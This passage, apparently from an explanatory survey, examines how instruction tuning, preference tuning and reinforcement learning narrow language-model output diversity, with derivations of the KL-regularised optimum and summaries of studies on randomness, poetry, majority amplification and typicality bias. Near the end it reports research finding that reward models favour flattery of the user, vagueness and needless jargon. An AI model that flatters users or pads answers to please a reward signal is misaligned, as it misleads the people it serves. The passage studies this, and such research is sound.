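Olmo 3 is one model family, tested at one size and a temperature of 0.6. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) studied another family, Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. It compared the base model with Meta's tuned version, Llama-Instruct, and with models from three successive stages (SFT, DPO and RL) of an open recipe called Tulu 3.

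The main tasks have an advantage over essays or stories because the correct behaviour is to be unpredictable. A loss of variety on them therefore can't be dismissed as the removal of mistakes.

In the simplest test, each model produced 1,500 random integers from 0 to 10. The tuned models favoured 7, as people do, and their distributions were roughly ten or more times further from uniform than the base model's. Of the tuned models, the SFT model was the closest to uniform and Llama-Instruct, which answered 7 most of the time, was the furthest. The base model also produced 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, which suggests that tuning strengthened an existing preference. In Janus's earlier comparison, however, text-davinci-002's ranking of numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's. The 70-billion-parameter models were further from uniform than the smaller ones.

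West and Potts then asked the models for ten random numbers in one answer. Some of the larger tuned models now had a more even overall distribution than the base model, but they achieved it by avoiding repeats, which made their sequences more predictable. In a random sequence of ten numbers from this range, the most common outcome is three repeats, and only about 0.15% of sequences have none. The base models also produced three repeats most often, while every tuned model most often produced none.

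Predictable players are easier to beat in hide-and-seek and rock-paper-scissors. West and Potts had each model play both games against a program with access to the probability of each move the model might make, which played the best reply to the most likely one. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B |
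|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 71.4 | 71.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Base | 33.8 | 51.0 | −21.6 | −15.0 |
| Tulu after SFT | −18.2 | 6.2 | −25.4 | −21.3 |
| Tulu after DPO | −50.0 | −30.2 | −34.9 | −34.0 |
| Tulu after RL | −55.2 | −33.6 | −40.1 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −13.0 | −38.0 | −36.9 | −50.1 |

The base models came closest to random play throughout, but still fell well short of it. In hide-and-seek, SFT lowered scores the most, by 52 points at the smaller size and 45 at the larger, compared with 32 and 36 for DPO. In rock-paper-scissors, DPO lowered them more, by about 10 and 13 points, compared with 4 and 6 for SFT. The most harmful stage therefore depends on the game, even for the same checkpoints.

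In rock-paper-scissors, the tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show. In a small contest with human judges, the base models wrote the most original poems, while the tuned models seemed to trade originality for pleasantness.

### A million poems

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, studied poetry on a much larger scale. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 19 models each write a request for every combination, so that the results would not depend on one choice of wording. Sixteen open-weight tuned models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then each wrote a poem for every request, producing about 1.13 million poems.

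All 16 models used the word "light" in more than 40% of their poems. Other habits were specific to particular models. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53%, while no other model used it in more than 2%. The Ministral 3 models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Many poems had unrequested titles, and 11 models used the title "The Weight of Light", for a total of 1,219 poems.

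These are failures of across-prompt diversity, which Karouzos and colleagues did not measure and which no reader of a single poem could notice.

The models nevertheless had a large repertoire. Even when only words within two lines of each other counted as rhymes, each model used between 9,817 and 20,077 different rhyming pairs. Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy because they rarely use this range. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of occurrences, depending on the model, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. For individual words, the figures were 46% to 62% in the models' poems and 25% in the human ones.

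The comparison with human poetry probably exaggerates the difference, because the human collection contained 1,442 poems while each model wrote about 70,000. A larger collection contains more rare words, so its top 1% includes more words. For example, the top 1% would be 100 words in a collection with 10,000 different words, but 500 in one with 50,000. Those words can therefore make up a larger share of the text even when the writer's habits are the same. Matthews and Hamilton warn that the human sample is small, unbalanced across forms and topics, and made up of poetry good enough to publish. Comparing equal numbers of poems on the same subjects would give a better estimate.

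The results also don't show which stage of training produced the repetition, because all 16 models were final tuned versions. Base models might overuse certain words too.

### Why the studies blame different stages

The studies that include a base model agree that tuning reduces variety. Karouzos and colleagues found less variety of meaning after all the tuning stages, and West and Potts found more predictable choices. Both studies also found losses at SFT and at DPO, so no single method is responsible.

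As the two games show, differences between tasks explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it. Peeperkorn and colleagues blamed DPO for the loss in story writing, but in Olmo 3, SFT accounted for most of the loss on story prompts in both supervised routes, with 56 points against 6 for DPO in Think and 49 against 9 in Instruct. Dang and colleagues blamed SFT for the loss in reasoning, but on algebra problems the main source of loss differed between the two Olmo 3 routes, which share a base model. In Think it was SFT, which removed 63 points, while DPO added 5. In Instruct it was DPO, which removed 42 points after SFT had left the model only 10 points below the base model.

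The order of the stages matters because a stage can remove only the variety that earlier stages have left. DPO appears to remove little variety in the Think route, but there was little left to remove. The same DPO training might have removed far more from a model with a broader range of answers. A percentage assigned to a stage therefore describes one sequence of training and does not measure how strongly the method narrows models in general.

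The stage at which variety appears to be lost also depends on which model is used for comparison. Instruct lost the most variety at SFT when compared with the base model, but when compared with the model its training actually started from, it gained variety at SFT and lost it at DPO. If a study starts with an instruction-tuned model and adds preference tuning, it can't measure what the instruction tuning removed, and all the narrowing it finds will appear to come from the preference tuning.

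The two routes end at similar points, 38% and 34%, and Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data determine when variety disappears but not how much remains at the end. This is thin evidence for a general limit, because there are only two routes and they share their first round of supervised fine-tuning. To separate the effects of method and data, researchers would need to apply the same preference data to several supervised models that differ only in the breadth of their examples, then vary the preference data while keeping the supervised model fixed.

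## Why does maximising a reward concentrate the output?

Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward, which is the average score of a model's answers. For a single prompt, the expected reward is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$$

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and r(y) is the reward for that answer. The sum is linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from an answer that scores 1.0 to one that scores 1.1 adds 0.001 to the total, however common the better answer already is. Because the gain never shrinks, the total keeps rising until the best answer has all the probability. If several answers tie for best, a mixture of them scores exactly the same as any one of them repeated every time.

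A model can therefore always reach the highest possible expected reward by giving a single answer. Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment model, trained without a KL penalty, came close to doing this.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL penalty makes the objective non-linear. Writing the penalty out in full and collecting terms gives

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\big[r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]+\beta H(\pi)$$

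where H is the Shannon entropy of the model's answers. The first part is still linear. It adds a bonus for text that the reference model finds likely, and by itself it would also lead to a single answer. Only the entropy term favours spreading the probability, and its weight is β.

The best distribution follows from one more rearrangement:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,G_\beta)+\beta\log Z,\qquad G_\beta(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

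Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π equals G_β. In the ideal tuned model, the probability of each answer is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z.

This result is older than the current debate about variety. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used it to ask whether a model trained with unlimited computing power and flawless optimisation would produce diverse output. They conclude that under common settings it often would not.

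Only the ratio of reward to β matters in this formula. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

### Three stories

Suppose a reference model writes one of three stories, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two have a reward of 1.0 and the third has 1.1. At β = 0.1, the third story's multiplier is e (about 2.72) times that of the others. Its weight becomes 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.544, against 0.5 and 0.3 for the others, so it gets about 40% of the total. At β = 0.01, its multiplier is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times theirs.

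| | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Effective number of stories | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.80 | 1.020 |
| β = 1 | 49.0% | 29.4% | 21.6% | 2.83 | 1.022 |
| β = 0.1 | 37.2% | 22.3% | 40.5% | 2.91 | 1.040 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.98% | 1.00 | 1.100 |

Moderate tuning slightly raises the effective number of stories because it makes a story that the reference model rarely wrote more likely. Further tuning reduces the number almost to 1. Nearly eliminating two stories raises the average reward by only 0.08.

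If all three stories had the same reward, they would also have the same multiplier, and rescaling would cancel it. The shares would stay at 50%, 30% and 20% for any positive β.

### Reward gaps and inherited bias

The two parts of the example correspond to the two main results in GX-Chen and colleagues' paper. Both follow from comparing any two answers under the optimum:

$$\log\frac{G_\beta(y_1)}{G_\beta(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

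If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, maximising the reward makes the ratio of their probabilities grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β at 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the higher-reward answer is more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The formula would magnify the gap just as much if it came from an error in the reward model or from raters' slight preference for familiar text, rather than from a real difference in quality.

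When two answers have equal rewards, the second term is zero and only the reference model's ratio remains. This is typical of verifiable rewards, where every correct answer scores 1. If a model starts out 15 times as likely to use one correct method as another, the optimum keeps that ratio. Lowering β does not change it, because β only scales the difference in rewards, which is zero.

If both rewards and reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely. The researchers tested this in a simulation with 100 possible tokens and two groups of good answers. One group had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of about −4.05. The other had a reward of 1.0 but was rarer, with a log reference probability of −5.95. The two should be equally likely when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132, and the simulated model's preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The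 first and third stories above should be equally likely when β is about 0.109.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2 at random. Both answers earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up outputting only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured.

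The theory doesn't fully explain this result. When both numbers earn the same reward, the optimum preserves their starting ratio, so a model that wrote 2 a fifth of the time should continue to do so. The starting bias explains why the model usually settled on 1, but not why it stopped writing the other number, unless it almost never wrote that number at the start. The word "most" also implies that some runs settled on 2, though the optimum would never make the less common number dominant. Something in the training process must have concentrated the output further.

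On open-ended requests, by contrast, training reduced variety less than the theory predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts, using scores from a reward model. Two standard algorithms reduced the semantic diversity of its answers from 0.220 to about 0.193, a loss of about 12%. The number of functionally distinct answers per prompt barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other, within the margin of error. Training normally stops well before it reaches the optimum, so the formula describes the direction of the pressure better than the amount of variety lost.

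The formula also doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward, so it can't explain the large losses of diversity that Karouzos and colleagues found at that stage of the Olmo 3 Think route. One possible explanation is that the training examples were narrow.

### Why forward KL is not a cure

The usual penalty is a reverse KL divergence, which averages over the tuned model's own answers. A forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's answers instead:

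$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)-\log\pi(y)\big]$$

Language models are flexible enough that the shape of the target distribution matters more than whether training minimises reverse or forward KL divergence. Textbooks often call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering", which suggests that switching to forward KL would restore lost variety. GX-Chen and colleagues trace this intuition to cases where the model is too simple to match its target. If someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, minimising reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both. A more flexible model can reproduce both peaks whichever divergence it minimises.

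Using forward KL as the penalty also changes the target itself. The optimum becomes

$$G_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards still have the same multiplier, so the reference model's bias survives intact. In the example, the first two stories keep their ratio of 5 to 3.

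Under forward KL, reward gaps no longer have an exponential effect, but they can still concentrate the output on one story. The third story's share is about 45% at β = 0.1, slightly more than under reverse KL, and rises to 92% at β = 0.01 and 99.2% at β = 0.001. When β is small, forward KL concentrates the output less than reverse KL does.

The mass-covering intuition has some basis, because a forward penalty becomes infinite if the model drops an answer completely. But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of how rare the answer becomes. With β at 0.01, making the first story a hundred times rarer, from 1% to 0.01%, adds only 0.023 to the penalty.

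GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that raising reward under a forward KL penalty is not the same as minimising a forward KL divergence to a fixed target. Except in trivial cases such as a constant reward, the target would have to change with the model during training for the two to match. Minimising forward KL toward G_β would mean supervised fine-tuning on samples from G_β, which nobody can draw directly. Generating many answers and training on the high-scoring ones roughly approximates this.

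### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

With human preferences, a reward gap often reflects disagreement between raters. If a share p of raters prefers A to B, a standard reward model that fits their choices exactly will set the difference between the two rewards to log(p/(1 − p)). Putting it into the optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

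*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this result for both RLHF and DPO, and reports that β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1. The raters' odds are therefore raised to a power between 10 and 100. If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and at β = 0.1 they become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The table gives the model's probability of choosing A when the reference model is evenly split.

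| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues apply the same reasoning to trivial choices. They argue that even if raters hardly care which of two synonyms appears in a sentence, the optimal model will use one of them nearly all the time. Judging by the table, this depends on β, since a 52% preference leads to near-certainty at β = 0.01 but only a 69% share at β = 0.1.

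Examples from a model tuned with DPO show how output can lose variety. Asked twice for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member, the model wrote about a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father both times.

Majority amplification can also affect problem solving. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates work, a model that tries them 40% of the time is almost certain to try them at least once in 16 attempts. At β = 0.1, the optimal model tries them 1.7% of the time, which reduces that chance to about 24%.

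At β = 1, the tuned model matches the raters only if the reference model is neutral. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A but the reference model already chooses A 90% of the time. The tuned model's odds of choosing A are then 9 × 1.5, or 13.5 to 1, so it chooses A 93% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats the KL penalty as a source of bias separate from errors in the reward model. It calls the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear, "preference collapse".

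Slocum and colleagues likewise blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity. That is only partly fair, since removing the penalty would raise the majority's share from 98% to 100%. The penalty's entropy term keeps B in use, but one coefficient controls both that term and the pull toward the reference model, so developers can't strengthen one without strengthening the other. Slocum and colleagues propose giving each term its own coefficient.

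Amplifying a majority can be useful. Raters in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used disagree about 37% of the time, and much of this may be error. If 60% of raters correctly identify the more accurate answer and 40% choose the other by mistake, a model that copied the split would give the less accurate answer 40% of the time. Concentrating on the majority's choice would avoid those errors. But a real difference in values can produce the same 60/40 data, so the reward model cannot distinguish the two cases.

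### Training without a penalty

Lambert reports that many recipes with verifiable rewards now omit the KL penalty, which amounts to setting its weight β to zero. This removes the only term in the objective that favours variety, so if there is a single best answer, the model should put all its probability on it. If several answers tie for best, every mixture of them is optimal, and the mixture the model ends up with depends on the course of training.

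Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse that path in a simplified model. It has a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each possible answer, and turns the logits into probabilities. Training changes the logits in very small steps, always in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The ratio between two answers then changes at the rate

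$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. The probabilities appear because the model learns only from answers it gives, and it gives likely answers more often. An answer with a positive advantage becomes more common, which makes its next update larger, and so on.

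In the first version of the three stories, the average reward is 1.02. The third story has an advantage of 0.08 and the other two have −0.02 each, so the third immediately becomes more likely and eventually dominates the output.

Under Sinha and colleagues' equation, equally good answers can move apart in probability only if the model also gives worse answers. If every answer has the same reward, every advantage is zero and nothing changes. Their stated claim is stronger than the equation supports. They argue that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal, because the answer that starts out slightly more probable receives larger updates.

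Suppose stories 1 and 2 both score 1 and story 3 scores 0. Each good story starts with an advantage of 0.2, but story 1 gets a larger update because it is more common (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, against 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06). If we follow the equation until story 3 has fallen to 1%, the split between the two good stories moves from 62.5/37.5 to about 79/21. The advantages shrink as the bad story disappears, so the drift towards story 1 continues, but much more slowly than the exponential rate that the paper describes.

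The paper also states that the equation holds whether or not training includes an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. This can't be right as written, because either would add terms to the equation and change the model that training produces. Elsewhere, the researchers say more cautiously that a KL penalty opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning.

In their clearest experiment, a program moved through a grid toward one of two goals with equal rewards. It could reach the first by 35 paths and the second by only 7. The program found both goals early in training, but by the end it went to the first nearly 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus. If it had chosen evenly among all 42 paths, it would have gone there 83% of the time. In language, an idea with many natural phrasings may have a similar advantage over one that is hard to put into words.

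An earlier forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, made a related argument about a model that completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. The model starts from an even split, but its probability of writing "wedding" reaches 73%, then 82%, then 88% within four updates, and keeps rising toward 100%. The post attributed the collapse to an estimate of the average reward that swings up and down, so that each "party" makes the next "wedding" look better than expected. A commenter replied that the swings came from keeping the learning rate constant and didn't cause the collapse. The commenter is right, but the model would collapse even with a steady estimate, because the reward for "wedding" stays above the average as long as the model sometimes writes "party". One of the post's two contributors later said he had come to think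 RLHF less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had first believed.

### Sampling noise

A model that earns the same reward for 1 and 2 can still stop writing one of them, and the reasons above don't fully explain why. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, point to chance as the cause. They show that an ideal update multiplies the probability of every answer with the same reward by the same factor, so the split among correct answers does not change. Real updates use a limited number of samples, and the resulting errors accumulate.

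A simple case shows how this reduces variety. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often. In each round it produces ten answers, and training then resets its probabilities to match the proportions in that sample. The expected share of A stays at 50%, but the share in any one run drifts, and once it reaches 0% or 100% it stays there. The chance that two answers from the model differ starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each round on average. After 20 rounds it averages about 6%.

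Huang and colleagues prove a more general version for a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples with the same reward for everything. The model's average change is zero, but its expected entropy falls if entropy is a concave function along the update (roughly, if a step in one direction lowers entropy more than an equal step in the other direction raises it). Entropy may rise in a single step, but it tends to fall over the long run. Expected entropy also falls if every answer has a reward of −1, although one might expect this to spread the output by penalising common answers the most. The researchers observed the decline in that experiment too.

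Huang and colleagues found that techniques for reducing noise in the updates also slowed the loss of entropy in ordinary reinforcement learning. This fits their explanation, though noise is probably only one of several causes.

They also separate the loss of entropy into parts. If ρ is the share of correct answers, the total entropy is

$$H=h(\rho)+\rho H^{+}+(1-\rho)H^{-}$$

where H⁺ is the entropy among correct answers, H⁻ the entropy among wrong ones, and h(ρ) the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct, which is never more than 0.69. In their experiments with a small Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, H⁻ was usually several times as large as H⁺. Total entropy therefore falls as accuracy rises, even if the model keeps every correct method it had. A fall in H⁺ is the real loss, and the ideal update would not cause it.

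### Does non-zero probability prevent collapse?

A KL penalty guarantees that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model could produce, because exp(r/β) is always positive. One could argue from this that a model trained with the penalty cannot collapse.

The premise is correct, but it only means that no answer's probability falls to exactly zero. At β = 0.01, the first two stories in the example both keep a positive probability, but a user would need about 5,500 attempts, on average, to see either of them. At β = 0.001, their combined probability is about 10⁻⁴³, so nobody will ever see them.

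Almost any language model, trained with or without a penalty, assigns every token a non-zero probability, because the function that turns logits into probabilities never returns exactly zero. The model Janus tested often put more than 99% on one token but still gave some probability to all the others.

Some evidence suggests that regularisation helps. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator to write plausible but faulty reasoning steps and a reward model to detect them. Removing the entropy bonus lowered the accuracy of a model that relied on the resulting reward model from 85.2% to 80.9%. But accuracy is an indirect sign of variety, and the result concerns a particular strength of regularisation, so it doesn't support a guarantee for every positive β.

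The penalty fails to prevent near-total collapse because even total collapse incurs only a limited penalty. Moving all the probability to a single answer y incurs a penalty of β × log(1/π_ref(y)). For the third story, which has a reference probability of 0.2, the penalty at β = 0.01 is about 0.016, while the average reward rises by 0.08.

Whether two answers both remain in regular use depends on their reward gap relative to β. If they start out equally likely, their probabilities at the optimum stay within a ratio of 10 to 1 only when their rewards differ by less than 2.3β. The gap must therefore be less than 0.23 at β = 0.1, and less than 0.023 at β = 0.01.

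## How does a preference for familiar text enter the reward?

When several answers have the same reward, the optimum under a KL penalty keeps the relative shares they had in the reference model, however small β is. This protects variety only if equally good answers receive equal rewards. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that they don't. They hypothesise that one cause of the lost variety is typicality bias in raters, a tendency to choose the more familiar and predictable of two equally good answers.

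### The psychology behind the hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues base the hypothesis on several findings about human judgement. The mere-exposure effect is people's tendency to like things more as they encounter them more often. Research on processing fluency suggests that people judge text as truer and better when it is easy to take in. The availability heuristic leads people to treat whatever comes easily to mind as more likely. Schema congruity theory predicts that people examine information less critically when it fits what they already believe.

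These findings make the bias plausible but provide little evidence of its size. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), a paper on recommendation systems, reports that in research on advertising and audiovisual content, each further exposure raised people's ratings by an average of 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. The gain was only 0.03 points when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. Such studies also tend to repeat the same item, whereas a rater usually sees an answer once, so only its phrasing or plot can be familiar.

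### From a bias to an exponent

Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the weight of typicality in raters' choices, and ε is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. They measure typicality by the log-probability that a base model gives to the answer, because a model trained to predict a vast amount of human text gives high probability to typical text.

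Putting this reward into the closed-form optimum adds a factor of exp(α log π_ref / β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The optimum already contains π_ref once, so the two combine:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The noise term cancels because it adds the same amount to every answer's reward. If α is zero, γ is 1 and equally useful answers keep their original shares. A positive α raises γ above 1, so the common answers among them gain share from the rare ones. This sharpens the distribution without changing the order of those answers. It resembles lowering the temperature to 1/γ, but it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens.

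The KL coefficient β now affects ties too, because a smaller β increases γ and widens the gap between equally useful answers.

The bias is in the choices the reward model learns to predict, so a better reward model would not solve the problem. Skobelev and colleagues make the same point and add that the effect persists no matter how much preference data developers collect.

### The test on HelpSteer

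To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, which gave 6,874 pairs. They checked whether the response with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. Their statistical model sets the log-odds of a higher helpfulness rating equal to α times the difference in average log-probability per token.

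The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with probabilities from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival had a 59% to 60% chance of being the more helpful one. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

The result shows that typicality predicts helpfulness ratings beyond what correctness explains, but not that the whole effect is bias. Two correct responses can differ in clarity, organisation and completeness, and a base model may well give lower probability to the less clear one. A rater who prefers the clearer response is choosing on merit, but the regression counts the choice as typicality bias. The regression also doesn't control for length, which can affect both helpfulness ratings and average probability per token.

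Zhang and colleagues counted how often the preferred answer in four more preference datasets was also the one a base model gave a higher probability. Across five base models, the rate was 4 to 12 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance. The pairs were not matched for correctness, so part of the excess may come from better answers being more probable. GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, and the Skywork dataset mixes sources, so the results don't reflect human preferences alone.

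One of the four is the set of Reddit summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues, whose labellers did not favour the more probable summary when tuned models had written both. Both results can be true if probability helps to distinguish a poor summary from a decent one but helps little once every candidate reads well. In that case α is not constant and may shrink as tuning proceeds.

### Three equally good answers

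Suppose three answers are equally useful and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, γ is 2, so each probability is squared and then rescaled. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, γ is 6.7.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias (γ = 1) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.80 |
| γ = 2 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 2.35 |
| γ = 6.7 | 96.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% | 1.17 |

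The bias also makes it harder for a rare answer to become common by being more useful. For the third answer to become as common as the first, its usefulness must exceed the first's by (α + β) × log(0.5/0.2). At β = 0.1, this gap is 0.09 without the bias and 0.61 with it. A gap of 0.09 means that 52% of raters judging on usefulness alone would prefer the third answer to the first, and a gap of 0.61 means that 65% would.

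These figures are illustrations, not predictions, because α in the HelpSteer test is not the same quantity as α in the formula. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, summed over its tokens. For answers of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.57/200, or about 0.003, on the sum. This lowers γ from 6.7 to 1.03, which would leave the three shares almost unchanged. Even at β = 0.01, γ would be about 1.29 and the shares about 55%, 28% and 17%. An exponent of 6.7 fits only answers about one token long, and a weight estimated from ordinary responses may not hold for answers that short.

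The bias can still be powerful with long answers, but it favours a kind of answer rather than a single one. Suppose half of a model's answers to a prompt are more typical than the other half by one standard deviation of the typicality differences in HelpSteer. Under the Llama estimate, the more typical half gains about 0.35 in reward. At β = 0.1, this multiplies its odds by exp(3.5), or about 33, and raises its share of the output from 50% to 97%. If the answers within that half are equally typical and equally useful, they keep their relative shares. The model would still produce many different answers, but nearly all would be of the same conventional kind.

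The formula also simplifies by using π_ref for two different models. In the typicality term, it stands for a base model, used to gauge what people find familiar. In the KL penalty, it stands for the model that tuning starts from, which has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning. If the two differ, the optimum multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a power of the base model's, so the starting model's most common answers do not necessarily gain probability.

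### What reward models add

The typicality argument would hold even if reward models copied raters perfectly. Real reward models also favour features that raters do not.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature became stronger while the rest of the content stayed much the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The researchers then compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three commercial language models used as judges.

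Across all features, the models went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For reward models, the rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which people liked too. On average, the strength of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with the human judges' choices, meaning that the reward model clearly favoured exaggerated features that people slightly disliked.

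The training data partly explain this preference. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models, when only one answer had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Such a mild association may reflect another quality the answers shared, such as expertise, but a reward model can learn to score the feature itself. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, including those in which the jargon serves no purpose.

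Some of these biases fit the idea of typicality better than others. Vague statements and lists are common in chatbot prose, but a preference for needless technical terms is hard to describe as a preference for familiar language. Reward models therefore push the output toward several kinds of text, not all of which are likely under a base model.

#### What the reward model inherits

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and the reward model's scores can retain traces of the original model's probabilities. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models on the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a possible reply, about 128,000 or 256,000 per model.

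Common English words tended to score higher than rare ones. The association was statistically significant in eight of the ten reward models for this prompt, in all ten when "best" replaced "greatest", and in seven when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. Positive words are more common in English than negative ones, which could explain part of the pattern. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, the association remained in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". The evidence for a general preference for common words is mixed. The researchers compare it to the mere-exposure effect and suspect that word frequencies learned in pretraining carry over into the reward.

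A second study gives stronger evidence of inheritance, though it concerns values rather than word frequency. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Google's Gemma with others built on Meta's Llama. The Gemma versions gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and the Llama versions to words about individual achievement, such as "success". The difference persisted when the preference data and training procedure were identical. The researchers found the same split in the log-probabilities of the underlying models, before and after instruction tuning. In all 21 pairings of tuned Llama and Gemma models, the Llama model gave "Freedom" a higher probability relative to "Love" than the Gemma model did, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

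This suggests that typicality bias can arise without biased raters. If a reward model retains some of its base model's tendency to rate likely text highly, its scores will contain a term like α log π_ref even when the raters were neutral. Collecting more careful judgements would then remove only part of the bias.

#### Familiar to which model?

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward scores were related to a narrower kind of familiarity, with the writing style of a particular language model. They took 4,800 answers to real user prompts, written by 24 language models, and calculated how predictable each answer was to ten models. They then subtracted the median for the other nine models from each model's result. The difference shows whether an answer is especially predictable to one model, such as a version of Alibaba's Qwen. They correlated these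 differences with the scores that five reward models gave the answers.

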